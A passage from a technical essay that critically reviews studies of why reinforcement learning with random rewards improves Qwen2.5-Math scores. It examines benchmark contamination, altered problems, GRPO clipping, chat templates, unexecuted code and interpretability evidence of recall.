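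| Benchmark | Base, no template | Base, with template | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 68.5 | 48.8 | 82.0 |
| AMC | 49.5 | 35.3 | 50.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 18.3 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 10.6 |
| LiveMathBench | 9.5 | 5.8 | 11.2 |

When both models use the template, post-training appears to add 33 points on MATH-500 and 15 on AMC. The gains shrink to 13.5 points on MATH-500 and about one on AMC when the base model runs without the template. On the two newer sets, the post-trained model still scores 3.7 and 1.7 points higher. Some of the improvement therefore seems to survive on unseen problems, but it is much smaller than the MATH-500 score alone suggests.

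Contamination can also hide an improvement, and this may have happened on AIME 2024. The base model without the template scores higher than the post-trained model on that exam but lower on AIME 2025, while the post-trained model scores about the same on both. Post-training may have improved the model's mathematics while making it less likely to reproduce memorized AIME 2024 answers. This is a conjecture, because the difference on AIME 2024 is less than two problems.

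A drop from one year to the next could also mean that the newer exam was harder. Balunovic and colleagues adjusted for this using human contestants' results. They assumed that a score at a given human percentile, such as the top 10%, represents similar performance in either year, and compared each model's 2024 and 2025 scores on that basis. Many models did better on AIME 2024 than their 2025 scores predicted, often by 10–20%. For QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team, the excess was about 40%.

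The excess was much smaller on the HMMT, a harder competition for school students. The HMMT is less prominent, so its problems may be less common in training data. The comparison assumes that problems that are harder for people are also harder for models. It also covers reasoning models, which could have been trained on AIME 2024 problems in post-training as well as pretraining.

Balunovic and colleagues also found large improvements that leaked test problems cannot explain. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained largely with reinforcement learning, scored 70.0% on AIME 2025 and 41.7% on HMMT 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a more conventionally post-trained model built on the same base, scored 25.0% and 13.3%. Both models came out before the competitions. These results show that post-training can greatly improve performance on new problems, but they involve a much larger model and informative rewards, so they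 don't support the gains reported from random rewards.

### Old problems with new numbers

*VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) altered problems from AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 by replacing numbers with variables, expressing each answer in terms of those variables, and generating up to five versions of each problem.

In one AMC problem, two cyclists start at the same time from cities 45 miles apart and ride towards each other at 18 and 12 miles per hour. They meet 27 miles from the first cyclist's city. If the speeds are 20 and 10 instead, the answer is 30. A model that had only memorized "27" would get the new version wrong.

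Yao and colleagues recommend a strict score, which counts a problem as solved only if the model gets every version right. By this measure, the five reinforcement-trained models with 7 billion parameters lost an average of about 39% of their score on AMC 2023, 57% on AIME 2024 and 67% on AIME 2025. The averages in the paper's abstract are higher (48%, 59% and 73%) because they include the base model. These losses exaggerate the role of memorization. If a model has memorized nothing and solves each version with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, it will solve all five only about 33% of the time and so appear to lose more than half its score.

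The loose score, which is the average accuracy over all versions, is a fairer comparison. On AMC 2023, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fell from 36.9% to 22.7%, a relative drop of 38.5%. Yao and colleagues see this as a sign of heavy reliance on memorized patterns. But the same model's score also fell on AIME 2025, which it could not have memorized, from 4.8% to 3.2%, a relative drop of 34%. That percentage is unreliable because the scores are so low, but it shows why a relative drop alone isn't enough to identify a leak.

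Checking whether the gains from training survive requires subtracting the base model's score separately for the original and the altered problems. The table shows the resulting gains in percentage points, using the loose scores. The first number in each cell is the gain on the original problems, and the second is the gain on the altered ones. The base model is Qwen2.5-Math-7B for the first two rows and Qwen2.5-32B for the others.

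| Reinforcement-trained model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oat-Zero-7B | 28.7 / 31.7 | 23.2 / 14.4 | 4.4 / 5.2 |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 21.4 / 27.2 | 5.0 / 5.5 | 5.2 / 4.2 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 58.9 / 58.3 | 42.9 / 43.0 | 33.8 / 29.4 |
| SRPO-Qwen-32B | 53.3 / 46.5 | 46.8 / 39.0 | 23.0 / 22.4 |

Most of the gains remain when the numbers are changed, and several are larger on the altered problems. This is hard to reconcile with Yao and colleagues' conclusion that some reinforcement-learning methods rely on superficial heuristics and fail to generalize beyond specific numbers. The models may well be inconsistent, as the strict scores suggest, but most of the improvement over the base model does not depend on the original answers.

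The clearest exception is Oat-Zero-7B on AIME 2024, where the gain falls by almost nine points, or close to three problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already answer four problems from that exam after seeing only 40% of the text. Recall may therefore account for a good part of the drop, though with so few problems, some of it could also be chance.

The altered versions don't completely rule out recall, because some keep the original answer. One AMC problem asks for the acute angle between lines with slopes 2 and 1/3, which is 45 degrees. Every altered version uses slopes that give the same angle, so a model that had memorized the answer would pass them all. In another problem, the original number is one of the five possible values.

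The set probably includes some unaltered problems. Yao and colleagues could turn 24 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems into templates, and the set contains 126 questions. Five versions of each template would make 120, leaving six questions for the six problems they couldn't alter. If they built the set this way, the loose score understates the effect of changing the numbers.

A model could also have memorized a worked solution and learned to apply it to different numbers. Balunovic and colleagues raise a similar objection to altered benchmarks in general, because the new versions still rely on the same reasoning patterns. And part of the gain may come from better formatting, which helps equally on old and new numbers.

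None of these four models was trained with random rewards. The comparison therefore supports the view that ordinary reinforcement learning can improve a contaminated base model, but it doesn't show whether gains from random rewards would survive. Testing a model trained with random rewards on the same altered problems would answer that question more directly than RandomCalculation does.

### How clean problems lose their value

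A new exam can contain old problems. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found similar versions of eight of the 30 problems on AIME 2025 and of one problem on HMMT 2025. The first AIME problem asks for the bases *b* in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. Someone had already asked on Quora for which bases *b* the number *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7, which is the same problem in different notation.

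Most of the eight are among the easier problems, and Balunovic and colleagues say these eight don't affect the overall results. That is reasonable for strong models that solve nearly all the easy problems anyway. It is less convincing for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose 6.9% average on AIME 2025 amounts to about two problems. If those are easy problems that closely resemble ones online, having seen the online versions in training could account for much of its score.

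Once an exam and its answers are online, developers may include them in the training data for the next model. AIME 2025 took place before the Qwen3 models were released, so its date doesn't rule out contamination in them. Researchers therefore need a later competition for each new generation of models. *USA*, for example, uses 33 problems from HMMT February 2026 alongside AIME 2025.

Balunovic and colleagues also count it as contamination when developers use benchmark scores to choose training settings or decide which version of a model to keep. If a group tries 20 versions and publishes the one with the best AIME 2025 score, that score will tend to be too high even though none of the versions trained on the exam. To limit this, Balunovic and colleagues test models within hours or days of a competition and use the settings the developers recommend.

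Generated problems can also become less useful as a test. A program like the one behind RandomCalculation can produce new expressions forever, but developers can use the same program to make training data. A later model might do very well on expressions it has never seen because it was trained on thousands of similar ones. Its score would reflect a real skill at that kind of arithmetic but would no longer be a good guide to its general mathematical ability.

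## Can the gains be explained without memorized answers?

Several proposed explanations for the gains from random rewards don't require memorized answers. One is that the clipping in GRPO gives random updates a consistent direction. Other proposed causes are the Python code that Qwen2.5-Math writes in its solutions, the chat template that lowers its starting score, and its general strength in mathematics. Most of these explanations could be true even if the model also recalls answers.

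### How clipping can give random rewards a direction

With coin-toss rewards, every answer has an average advantage of zero, so one would expect the updates to cancel out. Shao and colleagues trace the exception to clipping, which acts on *r*, the ratio of a token's current probability to its original one. If the advantage is positive, raising *r* increases the objective, but only until *r* reaches 1 + ε. If the advantage is negative, lowering *r* increases the objective, but only until *r* reaches 1 − ε. Averaged over many coin tosses, the push on *r* is

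$$\text{average push}=\begin{cases}+\mu & \text{if } r<1-\epsilon\\ \ \ 0 & \text{if } 1-\epsilon\le r\le 1+\epsilon\\ -\mu & \text{if } r>1+\epsilon\end{cases}$$

where μ is half the average size of the advantage, or about 0.48 for groups of 16 answers. Between the two limits, positive and negative advantages cancel out. Above the upper limit, positive advantages have no further effect, so the negative ones pull the token back down. Below the lower limit, the positive ones pull it back up.

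Wu and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two tokens and ε = 0.2. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. Random updates can move it past either limit, so the corrections balance. A token with a probability of 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02, and it can never reach the upper limit because no probability can exceed 1. Clipping therefore partly reverses large enough random decreases in its probability but leaves random increases in place. The same is true of every token with a probability above 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

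Small increases of this kind can add up over a long solution. If a solution depends on ten tokens that each have a probability of 0.85, the model writes all ten about 20% of the time. At 0.95 each, that rises to about 60%.

The two groups use the same derivation but disagree about what the favoured tokens are. Shao and colleagues infer that random rewards strengthen habits the model already had, such as writing code. Wu and colleagues infer that the favoured tokens are stored answers, because the model assigned consistently high probabilities to the numbers in its MATH-500 answers before training. The derivation is compatible with both interpretations, since it applies to any token the model strongly favours.

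The version by Wu and colleagues also has a gap. They say that the memorized answers were already likely and only the answer format was unlikely, so the model retrieves the answers once training has taught it the format. But clipping favours tokens that are already likely, so it doesn't explain how random rewards could teach an unlikely format.

Shao and colleagues tested their explanation by removing clipping. In one run they switched it off in the code. In two others they changed the batch sizes so that the model made only one update per batch of answers, which keeps *r* at 1. With clipping, random rewards raised the MATH-500 score as before and made the model write more code. Without it, they produced no reliable gain in 650 steps, though results depended heavily on the random seed and some runs also reached high scores.

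### Is the effect of clipping large enough?

Peter Chen and colleagues dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problem collection with random rewards, several times each with and without clipping. Their results were nearly the reverse. The model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it.

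They also measured how often clipping took effect. It never applied to more than 0.2% of tokens, and the average was about 0.1%, or roughly four tokens in an answer of 4,096. From this they calculated a bound on its influence. Let *N* be the sum of *r*Â over all the tokens of an answer without clipping, and let *C* be the total change that the upper limit makes to that sum. With their training settings,

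$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[|N|]}{\mathbb{E}[|C|]}\ \geq\ 17.15$$

so the clipping correction is on average at least 17 times smaller than the unclipped sum. Chen and colleagues conclude that it is too small to provide a meaningful learning signal.

The bound compares sizes but not directions, which weakens that conclusion. With random rewards, *N* is as likely to be negative as positive, so its effects tend to cancel over many answers. In GRPO, clipping removes pushes in only one direction at each limit, so its effects need not cancel. Over *n* independent draws, a consistent push grows in proportion to *n*, while random noise grows only in proportion to √*n*. A push 17 times smaller than the noise would therefore equal it after about 17², or roughly 300, draws. The bound therefore can't rule out that clipping matters, but this doesn't show that it does, because the true ratio may be far above 17.

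The training runs are better evidence. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment six times at each of two stricter clipping limits, ε = 0.15 and ε = 0.1. Some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones ended near 70% on MATH-500 regardless of the limit. If clipping caused the gain, we would expect its strength to make more difference. Both groups also saw improvement in some runs without clipping, so it isn't necessary for the gain, though it may still affect how often a run succeeds.

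Chen and colleagues suggest that prompts may explain part of the disagreement. They say that Shao's group left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box. But the June 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards* states that Qwen2.5-Math received its official system prompt, which includes that instruction. The disagreement may therefore come from another part of the set-up or from the random seeds.

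Oertell and colleagues, in *Heuristics Considered Harmful* (2025), doubt that random rewards produce a consistent gain. According to Chen and colleagues, random rewards in the Oertell experiments did not reliably improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Oertell and colleagues attribute the reported gains to heuristics in the training algorithm and to artifacts of evaluation.

Unlike Shao and colleagues, they trained on MATH problems, cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, and used batches half as large and a learning rate one-fifth as high. At that lower rate, the model changes much less in the same number of steps, so a slow effect might not have had time to appear. Their results still show that random rewards fail under some reasonable settings, and anyone who reports a gain from a single run should take that into account.

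### Lower entropy

Chen and colleagues find that clipping has a consistent effect on entropy. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

Their analysis of training without clipping explains the rise. For a small learning rate η and groups of *G* answers, the average change in entropy after one update is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{H}_{\text{new}}-\mathcal{H}_{\text{old}}]\approx-\frac{1-2^{1-G}}{G}\,\Phi\,\eta^2$$

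where Φ depends on how one-sided the model's choices already are. If the model has only two options, with probabilities β and 1 − β, then

$$\Phi = 1+(1-2\beta)\log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

This is positive when β lies between about 0.18 and 0.82. Random updates therefore tend to make a choice more one-sided within that range and more even outside it. The token with a probability of 0.85 is just outside the range, so without clipping its probability would tend to fall. Chen and colleagues estimated Φ for 500 training problems and found it negative for 358, which fits the rise in entropy.

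With clipping, random rewards act somewhat like methods that deliberately train a model to be more confident. That could raise scores if the model already puts most of its probability on correct solutions, but it could equally strengthen wrong ones. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on past AIME problems, which are much harder for it, accuracy fluctuated without clear improvement even though entropy fell. In the runs without clipping, accuracy often rose along with entropy. A change in entropy alone therefore can't explain the gains.

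### Python code that never runs

Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in more of its answers as its scores rose. Shao and colleagues found that it did so in 65.0% of its MATH-500 answers before training, although it could not run the code. With most rewards, the share rose to about 90% within 15 training steps. With random rewards, it rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6%.

In one example, the model had to find the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). It wrote a short program that applied the distance formula, predicted the program's output as ordinary text (10.816653826391969), and then gave the correct answer, 3√13.

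Writing code can help even if nobody runs it, because it makes the model name the quantities, choose a formula and put the steps in order before it answers. That would be a real method of solving problems that would also work on problems the model hasn't seen.

Before training, the model answered 60.9% of problems correctly when it used code and about 28% when it used only words. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% for words, but only 28% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) If these two rates had stayed the same while the share of answers with code rose to 95.6%, the overall score would have risen by about ten points, to about 59.5%. Random rewards added 21.4 points, so using code more often can explain only about half of the gain unless accuracy also improved on the problems where the model switched to code.

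After 150 training steps with random rewards, accuracy rose from 23.9% to 69.0% on problems where the model had switched from words to code. These problems account for most of the gain up to that point. Accuracy fell by about three points on problems where the model used code both before and after training. But it rose by 48.5 points on the small group where the model used only words both times, so many of the original answers in words must have been wrong for some reason other than a lack of code.

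Shao and colleagues also increased the use of code directly. When they made each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python," Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's rose from 36.2% to 60.4%. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. Rewarding the two Qwen2.5-Math models for any answer that contained the word "python" worked at least as well as the prompt. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the study, writes in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that RLVR helps these models largely by getting them to use code more.

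Shao and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, testing several rewards with the added rule that no answer containing Python could earn one. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as their explanation predicts. Training on incorrect labels still raised the model's MATH-500 score as much as before, though the gains on AMC and AIME shrank. Using code is therefore one way to raise the score, but there must be others. They suggest that training may also help by reducing repetition.

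The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, but its accuracy was much lower with code (39.9%) than without it (61.5%). Almost all of its gain from correct rewards, majority votes and incorrect labels came from problems where it stopped using code. Random rewards, which carry no information about which method works better, didn't help it. This is what one would expect if random rewards strengthen whatever a model already tends to do, since writing code helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but hurt Qwen2.5-7B.

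This case is harder to explain by recall alone, because the completion test suggests that Qwen2.5-7B had memorized part of MATH-500 too. If random rewards mainly brought out memorized answers, the model should have gained at least a little, unless its poor code cancelled the benefit.

Using code doesn't rule out recall. A memorized solution may itself contain Python, and in one AIME 2024 example the model's program ended in a correct output that no visible calculation produced. Shao and colleagues argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B works problems out, because it still gives correct answers when the numbers change. But its AMC score fell by more than a third when Yao and colleagues changed the numbers. Shao and colleagues also found that the model stopped using code when they retold a problem as a different story. They conclude that it saw many solutions with code in pretraining, but its sensitivity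 to wording could also mean that it had seen those particular problems.

Wu and colleagues reject the code explanation because the model's answers before and after training were more similar with random rewards than with correct rewards. The difference is small, and it doesn't show whether the shared text came from a memorized solution. Answers that switched from words to Python should look quite different from the originals, so separate similarity scores for those answers would be more useful than the average.

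### A starting score that was too low

The chat template can account for a gain of about the observed size. The table compares the MATH-500 scores that Wu and colleagues measured before training, in percent, with the effect of random rewards in experiments by Shao's and Wu's groups.

| Model | With template | Without template | Difference | Effect of random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.6 | 72.2 | 21.6 | Gain of 21.4 points |
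| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 67.6 | 27.6 | No clear gain |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 82.2 | 83.6 | 1.4 | Marginal gain |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.8 | 43.6 | 4.8 | Little effect or a loss |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gain from random rewards almost exactly matches the loss from the template. The model reached 70.8% after Shao's group trained it with random rewards, and the successful runs by Chen and colleagues ended near 70%. Without any of this training, the base model scored 68.8% when placeholder text was added before the question. These results suggest that the base model could score about 70% from the start and that the usual set-up lowered its score.

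This may also explain why random updates help at all, with or without clipping. If one unfamiliar element in the prompt makes a model perform far below its ability, many different updates could move it away from the behaviour that the prompt causes. Some would fail, which fits the large differences between random seeds. Few would take the model much beyond 70%, because random rewards carry no information about how to solve the remaining problems.

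The template explanation also fits the two instruction-tuned models. They had already learned to handle this markup, so they had little to recover and gained little or nothing. The exception is Qwen2.5-7B, which had the most to recover but didn't gain from random rewards, perhaps because they strengthened its poor use of code. The same group's blog post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* also reports that the results held with several prompts, so the explanation can't depend on one badly chosen prompt.

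Correct rewards took Qwen2.5-Math-7B further, to 78.5%, which is about six points above the untrained model's score without the template. The comparison is approximate because the two scores come from different research groups, but it suggests that up to 23 of the 29.1 points gained with correct rewards came from restoring the model's normal performance.

None of this shows how the model arrives at the answers it recovers. The template also suppressed signs of memorization in the partial-prompt test, so training that undoes the template's effect could restore both memorized answers and real problem-solving.

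### Do stronger models gain from random rewards?

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards help any model strong enough for its training problems. Their main example is R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on solutions from its larger model R1. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but at about step 150 the updates grew out of control and performance collapsed. It also improved with clipping. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, made early gains when Chen and colleagues trained it on past AIME problems with random rewards. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't improve as much.

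These results show that the effect isn't confined to Qwen2.5-Math, but they are weaker evidence about contamination. The paper contradicts itself on whether the Llama model is contaminated. Its main text says that the model's base and its teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, while an appendix describes Llama and QwQ as uncontaminated because nobody has reported otherwise. QwQ comes from the same developers as Qwen2.5, so it is hardly an independent check. Reasoning models also write long answers, which the experiments limited to 8,192 tokens, so part of the gain could come from finishing more answers within that limit.

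To explain why strength should matter, Chen and colleagues calculate how much useful signal random rewards destroy. Suppose *n* of *G* answers are correct. After GRPO subtracts the group's mean, accurate rewards would give the correct answers a total of *n*(1 − *n*/*G*). With coin tosses, the total varies around zero. The difference between the two is what they call damage, with

$$\text{mean damage}=\frac{n(G-n)}{G},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{n(G-n)}{4G}$$

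With eight correct answers out of 16, the mean damage is 4 and the variance is 1. With 14 correct, the mean falls to 1.75 and the variance to about 0.44. This fits the observation that models starting near 70% train more smoothly than models starting near 50%.

This account doesn't explain why a strong model would improve. On average, the damage cancels the entire push towards correct answers that accurate rewards would have provided. The formulas are also symmetric, so they give the same damage for a model with two correct answers out of 16 as for one with 14. Chen and colleagues add that in stronger models, less of the damage comes from rewarding wrong answers and more from failing to reward right ones. That distinguishes strong models from weak ones, but the average push towards correct answers is still zero.

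Wu and colleagues reject model strength as an explanation because random rewards brought no reliable improvement on their generated arithmetic problems. But Chen and colleagues define strength relative to the problems at hand. A model can be strong on MATH-500 and weak on ten-step calculations with long decimals, so they would expect it to fail on the calculations.

### Gains on synthetic problems and random text

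A more direct test is to use problems that the model can't have seen. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that random rewards can raise scores on such problems. They trained checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its development and tested them on synthetic arithmetic problems. Early checkpoints barely improved, even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but little with random ones. Once the model had entered mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected and task-focused data, random rewards also produced large gains in some runs.

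They then separated the effect of the model from the effect of the answers it trains on. They took one checkpoint from the end of ordinary pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, and collected answers from each. They trained both checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The table shows results from 16 runs in each condition, with accuracy in percent and mean gains in percentage points.

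| Source of the answers | Model in training | Initial accuracy | Best final accuracy | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 9.5 | 0.6 |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5 | 80.0 | 4.5 |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5 | 57.0 | 13.7 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that the quality of the sampled answers can't be the whole explanation, because the two models learned different amounts from the same material. They propose that the outcome depends on "reachability," the highest average score a model can reach from its current state with a given training method and budget.

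The best results make the effect look larger than it is. In the second row, the run that reached 80.0% gained 66.5 points. All 16 runs together gained 72 points, so the other 15 gained less than half a point each on average. The last row is stronger evidence because the average gain there is almost 12 points even without the best run. Choosing the best run also requires knowing the correct answers, which random rewards are supposed to exclude.

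In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line in a set format. Training a mid-training checkpoint on these inputs with random rewards raised its accuracy on the synthetic test from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% at every measurement in all 32 runs. They report the same pattern for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

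The model can't have learned any mathematics from random tokens, and it can't have memorized the answers to newly generated problems. This result is the clearest evidence that random rewards can raise a mathematics score without recall of the test answers, but it doesn't show which ability the training brought out. The instruction specifies both a chain of reasoning and an answer format, so the model may have become more likely to reason step by step, or it may only have learned to give its answer in the format the grading program reads.

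The results also don't directly apply to Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, where the test problems are old and the model can complete more than half of them from partial text. They do show that a gain from random rewards is not enough to diagnose contamination. However, Shao and colleagues found that random rewards had almost no effect on the finished OLMo2-7B, so the gains on synthetic problems may depend on the task, the prompt or the stage of training.

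### What each explanation covers

| Explanation | What it explains | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | How rewards without information can strengthen existing habits | Gains in runs without clipping |
| Code reasoning | Gains from prompts that ask for Python, and the lack of a gain from random rewards in Qwen2.5-7B | Gains on answers without code, and gains from incorrect labels when code earns no reward |
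| Chat template | The size of the gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the small effect on instruction-tuned models | Why random rewards don't help Qwen2.5-7B, and the extra gain from correct rewards |
| Model strength | Steadier training in accurate models and poor results on harder training problems | Why random rewards would favour correct answers at all |
| Recall | Correct answers to incomplete problems, and larger gains on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025 | Gains on synthetic problems |

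The chat template is the best explanation for the size of the gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the model's use of code helps explain why other models respond differently. Both explanations work without memorized answers, but they don't rule out memorization, because a model that recovers its normal performance also recovers access to whatever it has memorized. Shao and colleagues separated the newly solved problems by whether the model used code or words, but not by whether it had memorized them, so their breakdown can't show how much of the gain came from recall.

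## What do the model's internals show about recall?

A correct answer looks the same whether the model recalled it or worked it out, so two groups have looked for other evidence of recall. Wu and colleagues compared the model's responses and token probabilities before and after training. Yan and colleagues searched the network for the parts that retrieve stored answers, then altered those parts and measured the effect on scores.

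### Responses that change little

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's wording changed less on MATH-500 than on RandomCalculation, as the ROUGE-L scores showed. Wu and colleagues found the same contrast with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities behind the words. At every position in a response, the base model and the trained model each spread their probability over the whole vocabulary. If *P* and *Q* are the two distributions, then

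$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where the sum runs over every token *x*. The result is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. It was much lower on MATH-500 than on the arithmetic problems. (Swapping *P* and *Q* changes the value, and the paper's footnote mixes up the labels of the two models, so it is unclear which came first.)

Recall would produce this pattern, because a model that recites a stored solution should use nearly the same words each time and give each word a high probability, both before and after training.

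But KL divergence also tends to be small wherever a model is already confident. Suppose a token has one competitor and training doubles its odds. If its probability was 0.5, it rises to about 0.67, and the divergence is 0.059. If it was 0.99, it rises to about 0.995, and the divergence is 0.002, about 30 times smaller. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was far more confident about the numbers in its MATH-500 answers than about those in ten-step calculations. The same change in odds would therefore produce a smaller divergence on MATH-500, even if the model had not memorized the problems and simply found them easy.

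High average similarity is also weak evidence about the gain, because the gain comes from problems that the model first got wrong. If a stored solution replaced a failed attempt, the old and new responses to those problems should differ quite a lot. The high average probably comes mostly from problems that the model could solve all along.

### How Yan and colleagues chose their suspect problems

Yan and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that Shao's group trained on spurious rewards. At least their perplexity measurements use the version trained on incorrect labels, which carry slightly more information than random rewards.

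Most of their experiments compare problems the model got right only after training, which they count as leaked, with "stable" problems, which it got right both before and after. They assumed that the model reached the stable answers by reasoning.

The labels are the weakest part of the study. New problems can also meet the criterion for a leak, so "suspect" is a better word than "leaked". The stable group may also include memorized problems, because a model that had memorized a problem well might answer it correctly from the start. The criterion would then count recall as reasoning. Yan and colleagues say they matched the questions on difficulty, subject and length, but matching can't remove the main difference, which is that the base model failed on one group and succeeded on the other.

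Yan and colleagues ran a completion test, but they used it to describe their groups rather than define them. Comparing the MATH-500 problems that the model could complete word for word with the rest would have tied the internal measurements to independent evidence of memorization.

Yan and colleagues used LiveMathBench as a clean control. The model improved on it slightly, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They infer that this gain came from better formatting or from abilities the model already had. The inference is sensible, and the same check would help on MATH-500. If the model improved on largely the same questions under different rewards there too, the same reasoning would favour formatting over recall.

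### Perplexity of the answers and of the whole text

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. For an answer of *T* tokens, let *p*<sub>t</sub> be the probability that the model gives to token *t* after reading the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer. The perplexity is then

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\left(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_T\right)^{-1/T}$$

A model that gives every token of the answer a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2. At 0.9 per token, the perplexity is about 1.1.

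Yan and colleagues measured perplexity at the start of training and after 50, 100 and 150 steps. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the perplexity of the correct answers fell while the perplexity of the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, both rose. They call the divergence in Qwen the "Perplexity Paradox" and conclude that the model lost some general language ability in exchange for a shortcut from the question to a stored answer.

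The rise in full-text perplexity is poor evidence of a shortcut, because it also occurred in the two models where Yan and colleagues see no recall. The training setup is a simpler explanation. GRPO trains the model on its own answers and never on the wording of the questions, and Shao's group had switched off the penalty for drifting away from the base model, so the model could easily become worse at predicting the questions.

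The remaining evidence is the fall in answer perplexity, which does distinguish Qwen from the other two models. But Qwen was also the only one of the three whose scores rose much. A model that starts to answer more problems correctly will usually give the correct answers a higher probability, whether it recalls them or works them out. The perplexity formula gives some support for recall, because it scores the answer directly after the prompt, without any written working. However, many MATH-500 answers are small whole numbers, and a model can make those more likely just by learning to end with a short answer.

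Answer perplexity stayed higher on LiveMathBench than on any of the other benchmarks. Yan and colleagues take this to mean that no shortcut formed there, but high perplexity could equally mean that the problems are hard. Only the change in perplexity during training is evidence of training's effect.

### Looking for the layers involved

Qwen2.5-Math-7B processes text in 28 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. Both add their output to the residual stream, a running list of numbers, and the model predicts the next token from the stream's final state. Researchers often treat MLPs as where a model stores facts.

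To find out which layers mattered, Yan and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the trained model on a problem, copied the output of one layer into the base model at the same point, and checked whether the base model now answered correctly. Copying MLP outputs worked better than copying attention outputs. Recovery of the correct answer stayed high through layers 18 to 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They proposed that layers 18 to 20, which they named the "Functional Anchor", trigger retrieval, and that the layers from 21 onwards, the "Structural Adapters", reshape the signal for output.

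Llama3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B showed no such pattern. This makes it less likely that the pattern is a general side effect of reinforcement learning, but training had improved these models so little that patching had almost no gain to recover. Patching also can't distinguish a stored answer from a solution method. It finds where the trained model holds something useful that the base model lacks, which could be a better way of calculating.

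Yan and colleagues also tested the three weight matrices within each MLP. They replaced one matrix at a time, using the matrix's average value for two of the three and random numbers for the third. They measured the resulting change in the output distribution with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that compares each distribution with the average of the two. The effect of two of the matrices peaked at layers 21–22, which Yan and colleagues interpret as where training changed the model most. As they describe the procedure, though, it shows how much the output depends on a matrix, not how much training altered it.

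They also used neural differential equations to fit a smooth curve to the path of the residual stream from layer to layer. The paths of suspect and stable problems separated fastest at layers 18–20. This agrees with the patching result, but it may reflect how hard the problems were for the base model, which was the basis for dividing them into the two groups.

In Qwen3-8B, patching produced no peak in the middle layers, much as in Llama and OLMo, but the matrix measurement showed a peak at layer 33. Yan and colleagues describe the mechanism as a systematic property of the Qwen family, but patching, the causal test of the two, doesn't support that.

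### Watching an answer appear

The "logit lens" translates the residual stream at an intermediate layer into the tokens it would produce if the network stopped there. Yan and colleagues applied it to a MATH-500 problem they consider obviously leaked. The problem gives the solution of −4 < 2(*x* − 1) < 8 as *a* < *x* < *b* and asks for *a* + *b*, which is 4. They sampled one response that ended in 4 and another that ended in 3.

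In the correct response, an early signal appeared at layer 19, and the MLP at layer 23 then pushed strongly towards "4". In the wrong response, the early signal was weaker, but the MLPs at layers 23–25 still pushed towards "4". Yan and colleagues conclude that the MLPs store the memorized answer and keep promoting it even when the model fails to use it.

The two responses, printed in an appendix, suggest another reading. In the correct one, the model divides by 2, adds 1, gets −1 < *x* < 5 and writes that −1 + 5 = 4, so the 4 is already in the text before it gives its final answer. In the wrong one, the model forgets to add 1 to the upper limit, so it has *b* = 4 and computes −1 + 4 = 3. The "4" inside the network could be this intermediate value. Neither response requires a stored answer, and a problem that takes three lines of school algebra is poorly suited to showing that one exists.

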